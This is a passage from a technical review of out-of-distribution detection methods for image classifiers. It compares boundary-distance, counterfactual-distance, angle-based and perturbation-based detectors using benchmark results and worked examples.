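Stoica and colleagues describe counterfactual distance as more accurate than the approximate boundary distance in fDBD. This is wrong as a claim about distance to the boundary for the searches they tested. If NICE reached the intended classes, its distances are also upper bounds on the boundary distance. The NNCE distances must then be more than twice the boundary distances on average, whereas fDBD's formula was within 1.5% of the boundary distance on Liu and Qin's network. Stoica and colleagues later say that nearest neighbours give a coarser distance than an optimised search would. When their detector does better than fDBD, it is more likely because the distance to other classes' training examples carries information that the boundary distance lacks.

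If the aim were to approximate the boundary distance, we could follow the straight line from the embedding to a neighbour and stop where it enters the neighbour's class region. Each class region is convex, so the line enters it once and then stays inside. Stopping at the entry point gives a closer counterfactual with almost no extra computation. For $B$, the distances fall from 4.027 to 0.253 for class 2 and from 7.602 to 3.669 for class 3, both close to the exact values.

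The methods differ greatly in running time. On a Tesla T4 graphics processor, Liu and Qin measured 0.53 milliseconds per image for their CIFAR-10 classifier, with or without the distance calculation. The network computes the logits anyway, and the detector can store the lengths $\|w_f - w_c\|$ in advance. CIFAR-10's ten classes require 45 lengths, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes require about half a million, which take up only a few megabytes. The Carlini-Wagner attack took 992 milliseconds per image and class on the same processor, or about nine seconds per image for all nine other classes.

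Stoica and colleagues measured 8.74 milliseconds per image for NNCE on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They used a 28-core CPU and timed only the score, so the figure is not directly comparable with Liu and Qin's. NNCE also has to keep all the training embeddings available, which for CIFAR-100 are 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers, or about 100 megabytes.

NICE is slower. In the worst case it tests 512 candidates in the first round, 511 in the second and so on, or about 131,000 in total for a single image and target class. Stoica and colleagues used only NNCE on ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet, because of the running time. Neither group reports a time for the quadratic program.

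### From distances to a score

Both detectors combine the distances in the same way. With $D(z, c)$ as the distance to class $c$ and $\mu$ as the training mean, the score is

$$S(z) = \frac{1}{C - 1} \sum_{c \neq f} \frac{D(z, c)}{\|z - \mu\|}.$$

fDBD uses the formula for $D$, and the detector of Stoica and colleagues uses the distance to the counterfactual. The score is thus the average distance to the other classes, relative to the embedding's distance from the training mean. Stoica and colleagues also define a version that works on pixels and uses the average training image as $\mu$, but found that the embedding version was faster and separated ID from OOD inputs better.

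In the three-class network, $A$ is 3.464 from each of the other two classes and 4 from the mean, so its fDBD score is $3.464/4 = 0.866$. $B$'s distances from the other two classes average $(0.232 + 3.232)/2 = 1.732$, and it is 3.606 from the mean, so its score is $1.732/3.606 = 0.480$. The table compares the three ways of measuring $D$.

| Embedding | fDBD's formula | Exact distance | Nearest training example |
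|---|---|---|---|
| $A = (4, 0)$ | 0.866 | 0.866 | 1.732 |
| $B = (2, 3)$ | 0.480 | 0.532 | 1.613 |
| $C = (40, 0)$ | 0.866 | 0.866 | 1.054 |

With the formula, a threshold of 0.7 would accept $A$ and $C$ and flag $B$. The exact distance raises the score of $B$, bringing it closer to that of $A$. A more accurate distance therefore does not necessarily make a better detector. The formula's error helps detection here because it lowers the score of the ambiguous embedding, $B$, without changing that of the typical one, $A$.

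In the ImageNet experiment described earlier, dividing by the distance from the mean improved FPR95 as well as AUROC. Liu and Qin report that FPR95 fell from 53.6% to 37.2% for textures, from 53.9% to 40.2% for iNaturalist, from 63.6% to 60.6% for SUN and from 68.7% to 66.4% for Places.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared many detectors on convolutional networks and vision transformers. They found that boundary-based scores did better when the embeddings showed more neural collapse and aligned more closely with the classifier's weights.

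### Which classes to include

Detection improved on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as Liu and Qin increased $k$, the number of smallest distances they averaged. Their theory does not explain this, because their two propositions are about the nearest boundary. The nearest distance alone would be a more obvious score than an average over all other classes, since the nearest boundary determines how easily the label changes and is the only one for which the formula is certain to be exact. The average may work better because the nearest distance depends on only one other class. An ordinary photograph of a cat may lie close to the boundary with "dog" but far from the boundaries with "ship" and "lorry", while an unfamiliar image may be fairly close to all of them.

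Some classes can still be left out to save time. When Stoica and colleagues computed distances on CIFAR-100 for only the 25 classes with the highest softmax probabilities, the time per image fell from 8.74 to 2.24 milliseconds, and FPR95 rose only from 13.8% to 14.9%.

The number of classes becomes a bigger issue in language models, which generate each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat every token in the vocabulary as a class and detect incorrect answers by averaging fDBD's score over all the tokens of an answer.

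The training data of language models is often secret and always too large to process again, so they replaced the training mean with the point where the logits of all tokens vary least. They calculated this point from the weights and offsets alone, and in a model without offsets it is the origin. They also averaged only over the $k$ alternative tokens with the highest logits, since the distance to an irrelevant token is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty.

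On commonsense questions answered by a small Llama model, the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was 68.6% with only the nearest alternative ($k = 1$), 69.2% with $k = 1{,}000$ and 68.2% with the whole vocabulary. The choice of $k$ made little difference, and averaging over all classes, which clearly helped for images, did not help here.

### Using an angle instead of a distance

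*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (Demirel, Fumero and Locatello, 2024) replaces the distance with an angle. For each class $c$ other than $f$, let $p_c$ be the point closest to $z$ on the plane where $f$ and $c$ tie, and let $\theta_c$ be the angle between the directions from the training mean to $z$ and to $p_c$. The score is the largest $\theta_c$.

The mean, $z$ and $p_c$ form a triangle, so the law of sines connects the angle to fDBD's ratio:

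$$\frac{\tilde D(z, c)}{\|z - \mu\|} = \frac{\sin \theta_c}{\sin \alpha_c},$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the triangle's angle at $p_c$. If the plane passes through the mean, $\alpha_c$ is a right angle and the ratio equals $\sin \theta_c$. In real networks the planes usually miss the mean. Demirel and colleagues found that $\sin \alpha_c$ had similar values for CIFAR-10 images and for textures. They conclude that this factor adds noise to fDBD and that removing it explains why their score works better.

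Their own experiments point to a different explanation. On an ImageNet network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls embeddings of the same class together, FPR95 was 32.78% for fDBD and 25.04% for the largest angle. Averaging the angles over all classes, as fDBD does with distances, gave 32.76%, so nearly all the improvement came from taking the largest value instead of the average, rather than from switching from distances to angles. The smallest angle did much worse, at 79.15%, which fits Liu and Qin's finding that the nearest boundary is a poor guide. On an ImageNet network with ordinary training, the largest angle improved FPR95 only from 51.2% to 49.3%, and AUROC fell slightly.

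Using the largest angle as the score can also rank inputs in the wrong order. In the three-class network, $A$ is 60° from both planes. $B$ is 3.7° from the plane with class 2 but 63.7° from the plane with class 3, so $B$ gets the higher score even though it is almost on a boundary. The average angle ranks them correctly, with 60° for $A$ and 33.7° for $B$. The problem is less severe with more classes. In a fully collapsed network with ten classes, the largest angle is 48° for an embedding at a class centre and 34° for one halfway between two centres.

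Demirel and colleagues also tested other reference points on the contrastive ImageNet network. Measuring each input's angles from the average embedding of its predicted class raised FPR95 from 25.0% to 43.0%. Measuring all inputs from the average embedding of one fixed class gave an FPR95 between 24.8% and 31.5%, depending on the class. Using the same reference point for all inputs thus seems to matter more than using the training mean.

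Scaling all of a network's embeddings by the same factor changes neither the angle nor fDBD's ratio, so scores from different networks are roughly comparable. Demirel and colleagues added the angle scores of three ImageNet networks and reached an FPR95 of 22.5%, better than any of the three alone.

### What happens far from the training data

The formula gives $A$ and the remote embedding $C$ the same score, but with the neighbour search the score falls from 1.732 for $A$ to 1.054 for $C$. The training examples are fixed, so the distance from a remote embedding to any of them is almost the same as its distance to the mean.

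The triangle inequality makes this precise. Let $r$ be the distance of $z$ from the mean, and let $R$ be the distance of the farthest training embedding from the mean. The distance from $z$ to any training embedding is then between $r - R$ and $r + R$. Averaging over the classes and dividing by $r$ gives

$$1 - \frac{R}{r} \;\leq\; S(z) \;\leq\; 1 + \frac{R}{r}.$$

As $r$ grows without limit, the NNCE score therefore tends to 1 in every direction, while the limit of the formula's score depends on the direction. In the three-class network, that limit is 0.866 in the direction of a class centre and 0.433 along a boundary.

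Whether a score of 1 leads to acceptance depends on the scores of ID inputs. In the three-class network, a threshold of 1.5 would accept $A$ and correctly flag $C$. In a fully collapsed network with ten classes, ID inputs would score about 1.49, so a threshold could still separate them from an input that scores 1. But Stoica and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test images scored only 0.32 on average. The nearest training embedding with a different label was typically much closer to the image than the training mean was, which suggests that these classes were far from fully collapsed.

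The scores average 0.32 and can't be negative, so if 95% of them are at or above the threshold, the threshold can be at most $0.32/0.95 \approx 0.34$. By the inequality above, every embedding more than about one and a half times as far from the mean as the farthest training embedding scores above 0.34, so the detector accepts it whatever the input shows.

The NNCE score treats a large distance from other classes' training examples as a sign that an input is familiar, so it can give a high familiarity rating to an embedding that is far from the examples of every class, including its own. The Mahalanobis detector should flag such an embedding, because it treats a large distance from the training data as a warning.

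## How well the score separates familiar from unfamiliar images

Both scores can be misleading when an embedding lies far outside the training data, but this matters only if real images produce such embeddings. Both groups therefore tested their detectors on new images from the network's classes and on several sets of OOD images.

### Results for fDBD

Liu and Qin tested fDBD on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using four OOD sets: house numbers (SVHN), textures, and two collections of scenes (iSUN and Places365). On average, fDBD had an FPR95 of 31.1% and an AUROC of 94.2%. The $k$-nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) was close behind, with an FPR95 of 33.7% and almost the same AUROC, while the softmax probability had an FPR95 of 60.8%. fDBD did not have the lowest FPR95 on any of the four sets, but it did not do very badly on any of them either. The Mahalanobis detector, by contrast, had an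 FPR95 of 7.6% on iSUN but 85.9% on Places365.

On ImageNet, with a larger ResNet-50, fDBD again had the best averages, with an FPR95 of 51.2% and an AUROC of 89.3%. KNN had the next-best FPR95 (54.0%) and the energy score the next-best AUROC (86.2%). Results varied widely between OOD sets. KNN accepted only 11.8% of the textures, while fDBD accepted more than a third of them, but fDBD did much better on the plants and animals of iNaturalist, accepting 40.2% of them against KNN's 59.0%.

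The training method mattered more than the choice between fDBD and KNN. Replacing cross-entropy with a contrastive loss lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 31.1% to 11.9% for fDBD and from 33.7% to 12.2% for KNN. In a DenseNet, another convolutional design, KNN did slightly better than fDBD (18.25% against 18.52%). In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, fDBD's AUROC was 92.9%, against 92.8% for ViM and 91.8% for KNN. With margins this small, fDBD's clearest advantage over KNN is that it doesn't have to store or search the training embeddings.

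Liu and Qin also combined fDBD with Scale, a technique that multiplies each embedding by a factor based on how much of its total comes from its largest values. This cut FPR95 on ImageNet from 51.2% to 20.9%. Scale also cut the energy score's FPR95 from 58.4% to 20.0%, so boundary distance no longer had an advantage over this simple function of the logits.

A useful detector should also keep accepting known classes in slightly degraded photographs. When Liu and Qin replaced the CIFAR-10 test images with versions with mild noise, blur or artificial weather, fDBD's average AUROC fell from 94.2% to 91.9%, and to 90.9% at the next level of corruption.

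### Results for counterfactual distance

Stoica and colleagues tested trained ResNet-18 networks from the OpenOOD project on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, each with four OOD sets. They averaged the results over three training runs per benchmark. They compared their two nearest-neighbour searches, NICE and NNCE, with fDBD, the six usual baselines and DICE, which computes the energy score after dropping the less important weights of the final layer. The table gives average FPR95 and AUROC in per cent.

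| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 31.54 / 90.68 | 56.98 / 79.32 | 45.28 / 87.01 |
| ODIN | 58.51 / 87.84 | 56.21 / 81.04 | 44.07 / 88.07 |
| Energy | 42.15 / 90.98 | 54.70 / 81.49 | 43.62 / 88.06 |
| DICE | 58.93 / 82.02 | 54.69 / 81.44 | 45.09 / 87.82 |
| ViM | 25.68 / 93.36 | 50.45 / 81.65 | 38.14 / 87.09 |
| Mahalanobis | 33.42 / 89.72 | 73.59 / 68.48 | 66.93 / 70.81 |
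| KNN | 24.07 / 93.07 | 53.33 / 82.90 | 38.95 / 89.08 |
| fDBD | 23.81 / 93.16 | 51.42 / 81.95 | 35.01 / 90.21 |
| Counterfactual distance, NICE | 25.80 / 93.50 | 22.30 / 95.28 | not tested |
| Counterfactual distance, NNCE | 29.47 / 91.26 | 13.79 / 97.05 | 33.55 / 92.55 |

The table corrects KNN's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from the 89.24% that Stoica and colleagues print to 93.07%, the mean of its four individual results.

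On CIFAR-10, the new detector is about level with the best older ones. NICE has a slightly higher AUROC than the others, but fDBD, KNN and ViM all have a slightly lower FPR95. The differences are much larger on CIFAR-100. Out of every 100 OOD images, fDBD accepts 51, ViM 50 and NNCE 14. The detectors that did best on CIFAR-10 did much worse with 100 classes, while the FPR95 of NNCE fell by half.

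The averages combine very different results. This table compares the new detector with fDBD on each OOD set, again as FPR95 and AUROC.

| Benchmark and OOD set | fDBD | NICE | NNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: SVHN | 22.50 / 92.93 | 5.69 / 98.66 | 5.79 / 98.55 |
| CIFAR-10: iSUN | 19.24 / 94.57 | 13.96 / 97.18 | 13.69 / 97.01 |
| CIFAR-10: Textures | 24.35 / 93.13 | 34.98 / 91.34 | 37.83 / 88.99 |
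| CIFAR-10: Places365 | 29.16 / 92.01 | 48.57 / 86.79 | 60.59 / 80.49 |
| CIFAR-100: SVHN | 53.53 / 80.67 | 0.40 / 99.86 | 0.04 / 99.99 |
| CIFAR-100: iSUN | 41.36 / 86.10 | 3.40 / 99.31 | 0.44 / 99.80 |
| CIFAR-100: Textures | 53.60 / 81.18 | 34.67 / 93.17 | 19.21 / 95.88 |
| CIFAR-100: Places365 | 57.18 / 79.85 | 50.75 / 88.78 | 35.47 / 92.54 |
| ImageNet-200: SSB-hard | 66.66 / 80.49 | not tested | 73.61 / 80.60 |
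| ImageNet-200: iNaturalist | 16.55 / 95.66 | not tested | 23.55 / 96.32 |
| ImageNet-200: Textures | 29.61 / 92.95 | not tested | 35.48 / 93.65 |
| ImageNet-200: OpenImage-O | 27.20 / 91.73 | not tested | 1.55 / 99.63 |

With the CIFAR-10 networks, counterfactual distance is better than fDBD for house numbers and iSUN but clearly worse for textures and Places365. With the CIFAR-100 networks, it is better on all four sets and almost perfect for house numbers, where NNCE misses only four images in 10,000. Stoica and colleagues understate this lead in their text by giving ViM's result on the same house numbers as 19.01%, which is its CIFAR-10 figure, instead of 46.37%.

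### One OOD set and the ImageNet-200 average

NNCE's lead in FPR95 on ImageNet-200 comes entirely from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. On the other three sets, fDBD has the lower, and so better, average FPR95, at 37.6% against 44.2% for NNCE. NNCE still leads narrowly in AUROC on those three sets, at 90.2% against 89.7%.

NNCE has a higher AUROC than fDBD on each of those three sets but also a worse FPR95. A small group of ID images with unusually low scores could cause this, and stray training examples near a boundary could easily produce such a group.

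The OpenImage-O result is odd. All eight older detectors accepted about as many OpenImage-O images as iNaturalist images, or more. At the same threshold, NNCE accepted 23.55% of the iNaturalist images and 1.55% of the OpenImage-O images. Stoica and colleagues attribute such variation to the structure of the datasets, but don't say what is special about this one. The result may be genuine, but a detector would also produce it if the OpenImage-O images had been resized or compressed differently from the ID images, because it could then detect the processing instead of the content. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would be worth ruling out because the jump is so large and appears on only one dataset.

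### The missing near-OOD tests

SSB-hard, whose classes are closely related to those of ImageNet, is the only near-OOD set in the three benchmarks. On this set, counterfactual distance (80.6%) and fDBD (80.5%) have only slightly higher AUROCs than the oldest baseline, the plain softmax probability (80.3%). The softmax probability has the lowest FPR95 of all the detectors, at 66.1%.

The CIFAR tests leave out the usual near-OOD sets, which for a CIFAR-100 network are CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. A large lead on far-OOD images may not carry over to these sets. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) count how many of a network's internal activations fall outside the ranges they had in training. On CIFAR-100, this count had an AUROC of 88.0% for far-OOD images, compared with 77.8% for the softmax probability.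 For near-OOD images, the count had a lower AUROC than the softmax probability, 77.5% compared with 80.3%.

Counterfactual distance may behave the same way. The best results for the CIFAR-100 networks come from house numbers and iSUN, which don't test whether the detector can tell an unfamiliar animal from the animals in CIFAR-100.

### How unusual the CIFAR-100 result is

The new detector's good results aren't explained by weak baselines, since the baseline scores from Stoica and colleagues are close to those in another detector paper, *CORE* (2026). *CORE* gives results for the same type of network and the same four OOD sets. Averaged over those sets, its AUROC figures are 79.3% for the softmax probability, 81.2% for energy and 83.5% for KNN. Stoica and colleagues report 79.3%, 81.5% and 82.9%.

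An AUROC of 97% is higher than other detectors reach on CIFAR-100. In the comparison by Yahiaoui and colleagues, the best established detector had a far-OOD AUROC of 82.9%, and the best version of their own detector had 88.7%. *OODD* (2025) reports 93.6%, but its detector updates a dictionary of stored features while it processes the test inputs, so it can use the OOD images themselves. These far-OOD averages include handwritten digits instead of iSUN, so they aren't exactly comparable with the 97%.

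No one seems to have independently replicated the CIFAR-100 result so far. Its size makes replication more important than it is for most benchmark results.

### What causes the gain

Stoica and colleagues present the CIFAR-100 result as evidence that a more accurate distance makes a better score. But fDBD's formula was within 1.5% of the true boundary distance on Liu and Qin's CIFAR-10 network. The error could be larger with 100 classes, because more regions can lie between an embedding and the class in question, but it would have to be far larger to explain why fDBD accepts nearly four times as many OOD images as NNCE.

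Results from the two counterfactual searches also contradict this explanation. NICE finds closer counterfactuals than NNCE, so its distances should better approximate the distance to the boundary. On CIFAR-100, however, NICE accepted 22.3% of the OOD images and NNCE only 13.8%. On CIFAR-10, NICE did slightly better. If the accuracy of the distance determined performance, NICE should do better than NNCE on both benchmarks, and fDBD should do better than either search.

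Stoica and colleagues' second explanation is that distances to more boundaries make the score more accurate. On CIFAR-100 the score averages 99 distances instead of nine. But fDBD averages over the same 99 classes, and its FPR95 more than doubled between the two benchmarks. The full results of Stoica and colleagues' experiment with fewer classes also count against this explanation.

| Classes searched | FPR95 | AUROC |
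|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14.93 | 96.85 |
| 50 | 14.06 | 97.01 |
| 75 | 14.10 | 96.95 |
| 100 | 13.79 | 97.05 |

Three quarters of the classes together lower FPR95 by only about one percentage point. With 25 classes, NNCE still accepts less than a third as many OOD images as the best older detector.

A more likely explanation, though only an inference from these results, is that closeness to other classes' training examples carries information that the boundary distance lacks. If so, the embeddings of OOD images lie closer to other classes' examples, relative to their distance from the training mean, than the embeddings of new CIFAR-100 images do.

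KNN also uses training examples, but it accepted 53.3% of the OOD images on CIFAR-100. This may be because being close to training examples of any class makes an image look familiar under KNN, whereas being close to examples of a class other than the predicted one makes it look unfamiliar under NNCE. An embedding in the middle of several classes is close to training examples of all of them, so KNN would tend to accept it and NNCE would tend to flag it. This doesn't explain why NNCE gains so much on CIFAR-100 and nothing on CIFAR-10.

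An experiment could settle the question by computing the score for the same three CIFAR-100 networks with the exact boundary distance from the quadratic program, keeping everything else the same. If the improvement comes from a more accurate distance, FPR95 should fall from fDBD's 51% to near 14%. If it comes from closeness to training examples, FPR95 should stay near 51%.

A second test would measure each NNCE distance only up to the point where the line to the neighbour enters the neighbour's class region. If FPR95 then rises from 14% towards 51%, most of the useful information is in the part of the distance beyond that point.

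The published scores can also be checked easily. Because fDBD's estimate is a lower bound on the distance to a class, an image's fDBD score is at most its NNCE score. The NNCE scores averaged 0.32 for CIFAR-10 test images and 0.19 for house numbers, so the average fDBD scores on the same networks can be at most 0.32 and 0.19, respectively.

An image at a class centre in a fully collapsed ten-class network has an fDBD score of 0.75. Real networks collapse less completely, so their average score could be much lower. But if fDBD's average for the CIFAR-10 test images were above 0.32, the NNCE scores could not have come from the formula in the paper, and the benchmark results would need recalculating.

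### How far rankings depend on the network

Even well-established detectors rank differently in different experiments. Liu and Qin, and Stoica and colleagues, both tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same four OOD sets. ODIN did far better than the softmax probability in Liu and Qin's experiment, with an FPR95 of 42.7% against 60.8%, but far worse in Stoica and colleagues' experiment, with 58.5% against 31.5%. The two groups used different trained networks and may have used different settings for ODIN. fDBD had the lowest FPR95 of the older detectors in both experiments.

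Part of the variation comes from the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training images. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports results for ten CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in their seed. With house numbers as OOD images, the FPR95 of the softmax probability ranged from 65.2% to 77.8%.

Other detectors can vary far more. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) also trained CIFAR-10 networks from different random starting points. The networks' accuracy hardly varied, but the FPR95 of KNN on house numbers differed by 47 percentage points between the best and the worst network. KNN's rank among seven detectors ranged from second to seventh. With CIFAR-100 images as the OOD set, the rankings were much steadier, and the energy score and the largest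 logit took the first two places every time.

Such luck probably does not explain the gap on CIFAR-100, because Stoica and colleagues ran all the detectors on the same three networks. But those networks share one architecture and one training method, and a detector that works well on them may work less well on networks built or trained differently.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured how much the training method affects OOD detection. They used eight OOD sets to test 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, which different groups had trained on ImageNet in different ways. The type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular combination of detector and network accounted for another 21%, more than either did alone. Without the near-OOD sets, on which all the detectors performed poorly, the combination's share rose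 to 33%.

fDBD did well in this comparison. It was among the five best detectors by average rank, and its AUROC was on average only about two points lower than on the standard network. SCALE, the technique that Liu and Qin had combined with fDBD, ranked first overall when used with the energy score, but its results varied much more between networks. Its average rank was only about fifth out of 21, so even the best detector was often not the best choice for a given network. Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or on statistics of the embeddings for networks with unusual training.

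The best score also depends on the network's architecture. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on four sets of training images, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used a separate model trained on images and captions to sort the OOD sets into near, middle and far by their similarity to the training images. On convolutional networks, the energy score and the largest logit were most consistently among the best scores for near-OOD images. fDBD was among the best for middle- and far-OOD images, but not for near-OOD ones. On vision transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure the error in reconstructing a new embedding from the main directions of variation in the training embeddings.

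They then tried to use eight measurements of a new network's progress towards neural collapse to predict which detectors would suit it. The prediction needs no OOD images. After learning from one type of convolutional network, the predictor produced useful shortlists of about eight detectors for another type, but it did not work reliably for vision transformers. No comparable evidence exists for counterfactual distance, which Stoica and colleagues tested only on ResNet-18 networks and a small digit classifier.

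The Mahalanobis detector's poor results can depend heavily on the set-up. It came last on ImageNet in Liu and Qin's experiment and on ImageNet-200 in Stoica and colleagues' experiment. But in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which introduces a harder set of OOD images for ImageNet networks, a detector from the Mahalanobis family, which includes newer versions of the original, was the best of 21 or within 2.3 points of the best for every network tested. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's ImageNet tests, a newer version that first rescales the embeddings to equal length was the best detector in 34% of cases, and the original was the best in 6%.

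All of these detectors had difficulty with the new images. The network that did best on other OOD sets had an average FPR95 of 21.2% on those sets, but 65.0% on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, even with the detector that worked best with it.

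## Measuring how far the output moves under a small change

The detectors described so far measure how much an input must change before the network gives it a new label. Other detectors fix the size of the change and measure how far the network's output moves. They are based on the assumption that training makes the output steadier around familiar inputs than around unfamiliar ones.

### The margin inequality

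The two measurements are connected through the margin, which is the logit of the predicted class $f$ minus the logit of another class $c$. The label can't change until one of these margins falls to zero. If the margin for $c$ is large and shrinks slowly as the input changes, the boundary with $c$ must be far away.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, turned this into a guarantee for individual inputs. Let $L_c$ be the fastest rate at which the margin over class $c$ changes anywhere within a distance $R$ of the input $x$. This rate is the local Lipschitz constant of the margin. The boundary distance $d(x)$ then satisfies

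$$d(x) \;\geq\; \min\left(R,\; \min_{c \neq f} \frac{\ell_f(x) - \ell_c(x)}{L_c}\right).$$

The guarantee can't exceed $R$, because $L_c$ only covers changes up to that size.

Suppose two images both have a margin of 4 over the only other class, and $R = 1$. If the margin of the first image changes by at most 5 per unit of change to the input, the image is at least $4/5 = 0.8$ from its boundary. If the limit for the second image is 20, it is at least $4/20 = 0.2$ from its boundary. A high limit doesn't imply that the boundary is close, though. The second image could be farther from its boundary than the first, because its margin may change that quickly only over a short stretch or in a direction that leads away from the boundary.

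The guarantee is useful only if the rate is local. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier would be almost flat within each class region and steep only between regions. A single constant for the whole input space would reflect the steep parts and give a poor guarantee everywhere else. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

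Finding the local Lipschitz constant of a deep network is difficult. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate it by computing gradients at random points near the input and extrapolating to the largest gradient they expect. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that this estimate can be too low when the sampled gradients are misleadingly small, which can make the estimated minimum distance larger than the true one.

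For a linear classifier, the inequality becomes an equality if $R$ is large enough. In embedding space, it gives fDBD's formula for the nearest boundary, with $L_c = \|w_f - w_c\|$. This rate depends only on the two classes. The rate can therefore distinguish between inputs with the same predicted class only if the change is made before the final layer, which is why the detectors in this section alter pixels.

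These detectors usually track a score based on softmax probabilities instead of the margin itself. The change in that score depends on both how far the margin moves and where it starts. With two classes, lowering the margin from 4 to 3 reduces the confidence by only 3 percentage points, from 98.2% to 95.3%, but lowering it from 1.5 to 0.5 reduces the confidence by 20 points, from 81.8% to 62.2%. A steady confidence may therefore only mean that the confidence was high to begin with.

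### PRO: searching for a lower score

Perturbation-Rectified OOD detection (PRO), by Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looks for the lowest score it can find near an image. It works with any OOD score that has a gradient:

1. Compute the score of the original image.
2. Compute how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel value.
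3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\varepsilon$ in the direction that should lower the score, and compute the score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image has moved $K$ times, and return the lowest of all the scores, including the original one.

PRO keeps the minimum score because a step can overshoot. Chen and colleagues found that large steps raised the scores of many OOD images even though the gradient pointed downwards. Suppose an ID image has scores of 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.94 along the way, and an OOD image has 0.95, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.79. The original scores are almost equal, but PRO returns 0.94 and 0.79.

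The best results came from combining PRO with GEN, a score that is high when the softmax probabilities are concentrated on one class. On CIFAR-10, this combination used five steps of 0.001 on pixel values rescaled to a standard deviation of about one. Chen and colleagues tested it with three standard networks on six OOD sets, two of them near-OOD. On average, PRO improved GEN's FPR95 from 41.04% to 29.60% and its AUROC from 90.30% to 91.79%. KNN was slightly better, with 27.52% and 92.19%, but unlike PRO it needs the training embeddings.

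Chen and colleagues expected PRO to work better on adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to increase their loss. If the average loss on altered ID images stays below $\mathcal{E}$, the average confidence on them is at least $e^{-\mathcal{E}}$. With a loss of 0.2, for example, it is at least 82%. Training gives no such guarantee for OOD images, so their scores can fall further.

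The table shows the average FPR95 and AUROC for the standard networks and for four networks designed to be more robust.

| CIFAR-10 network | GEN | GEN with PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.04 / 90.30 | 29.60 / 91.79 |
| LRR | 42.85 / 92.14 | 19.82 / 95.00 |
| LRR-CARD-Deck | 21.42 / 93.67 | 23.91 / 94.13 |
| Binary-CARD-Deck | 25.15 / 92.60 | 27.21 / 92.68 |
| AugMix | 24.23 / 93.22 | 23.92 / 93.36 |

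The result is impressive for the LRR network, where KNN reached only 30.04% and 93.27%. But it comes from a single trained network, and PRO made little difference on the other three robust networks, where GEN already worked well. Chen and colleagues call the LRR network adversarially trained, but they chose it from a ranking of networks that withstand common corruptions such as noise and blur, so the argument about adversarial loss may not apply to it.

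Adversarial training doesn't seem to help OOD detection in general. In Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of 56 ImageNet networks, the adversarially trained ones had lower accuracy and smaller margins than the standard network. Among networks less accurate than the standard one, OOD detection tended to get worse as accuracy fell. PRO was not among the 21 detectors tested, but the margin inequality suggests caution, because a network whose output changes more slowly has more distant boundaries only if its margins don't shrink by as much.

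PRO's advantage also disappears on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, it changed GEN's FPR95 from 54.4% to 54.7% for near-OOD images and from 56.7% to 56.1% for far-OOD images. On ImageNet, the far-OOD figure rose from 35.6% to 37.2%. Chen and colleagues found that the same small change moved the scores of ID images more in networks with more classes, which leaves a smaller difference between ID and OOD images for PRO to use.

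### ODIN: raising the score instead

ODIN takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ in the opposite direction, to raise the softmax probability $S$ of the predicted class. For a small step, the effect is approximately

$$\log S(\tilde x) \approx \log S(x) + \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x \log S(x)\|_1,$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered image and the last factor adds up the absolute sizes of the gradient over all pixel values. Liang and colleagues found that when an ID image and an OOD image had the same softmax score, the ID image tended to have the larger gradient. The step therefore raises its score more.

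They often divided the logits by 1,000 before applying softmax. The score then depends almost entirely on the average margin over the other classes. fDBD rescales and averages these same margins.

The reasoning behind ODIN seems to contradict that behind PRO. If ID images have steeper scores, a small step downwards should lower their scores more than those of OOD images, and PRO should make detection worse. The contradiction may be partly because Chen and colleagues compared average changes over all images. Many ID images start with a confidence near 100%, where softmax is almost flat, so their scores can change less on average even if they are steeper than those of OOD images with the same confidence. But this doesn't explain why lowering the scores helps to separate images that start with equal scores. PRO takes several steps, so it may find steep drops that don't show in the gradient at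 the original image. The two groups also used different networks and OOD sets, and neither tested the two explanations against each other.

Later results favour PRO. Liang and colleagues reported that ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 network tested on cropped TinyImageNet photographs. But in Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ODIN's average FPR95 was 63.8%, against 37.2% for the plain softmax probability. Chen and colleagues argue that ODIN increases misplaced confidence in near-OOD images but adds little for ID images that already have high confidence. Liang and colleagues also tuned ODIN for each OOD set on 1,000 of its images, although they report that the choice of tuning images hardly mattered.

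### ROSS: the spread of scores under random noise

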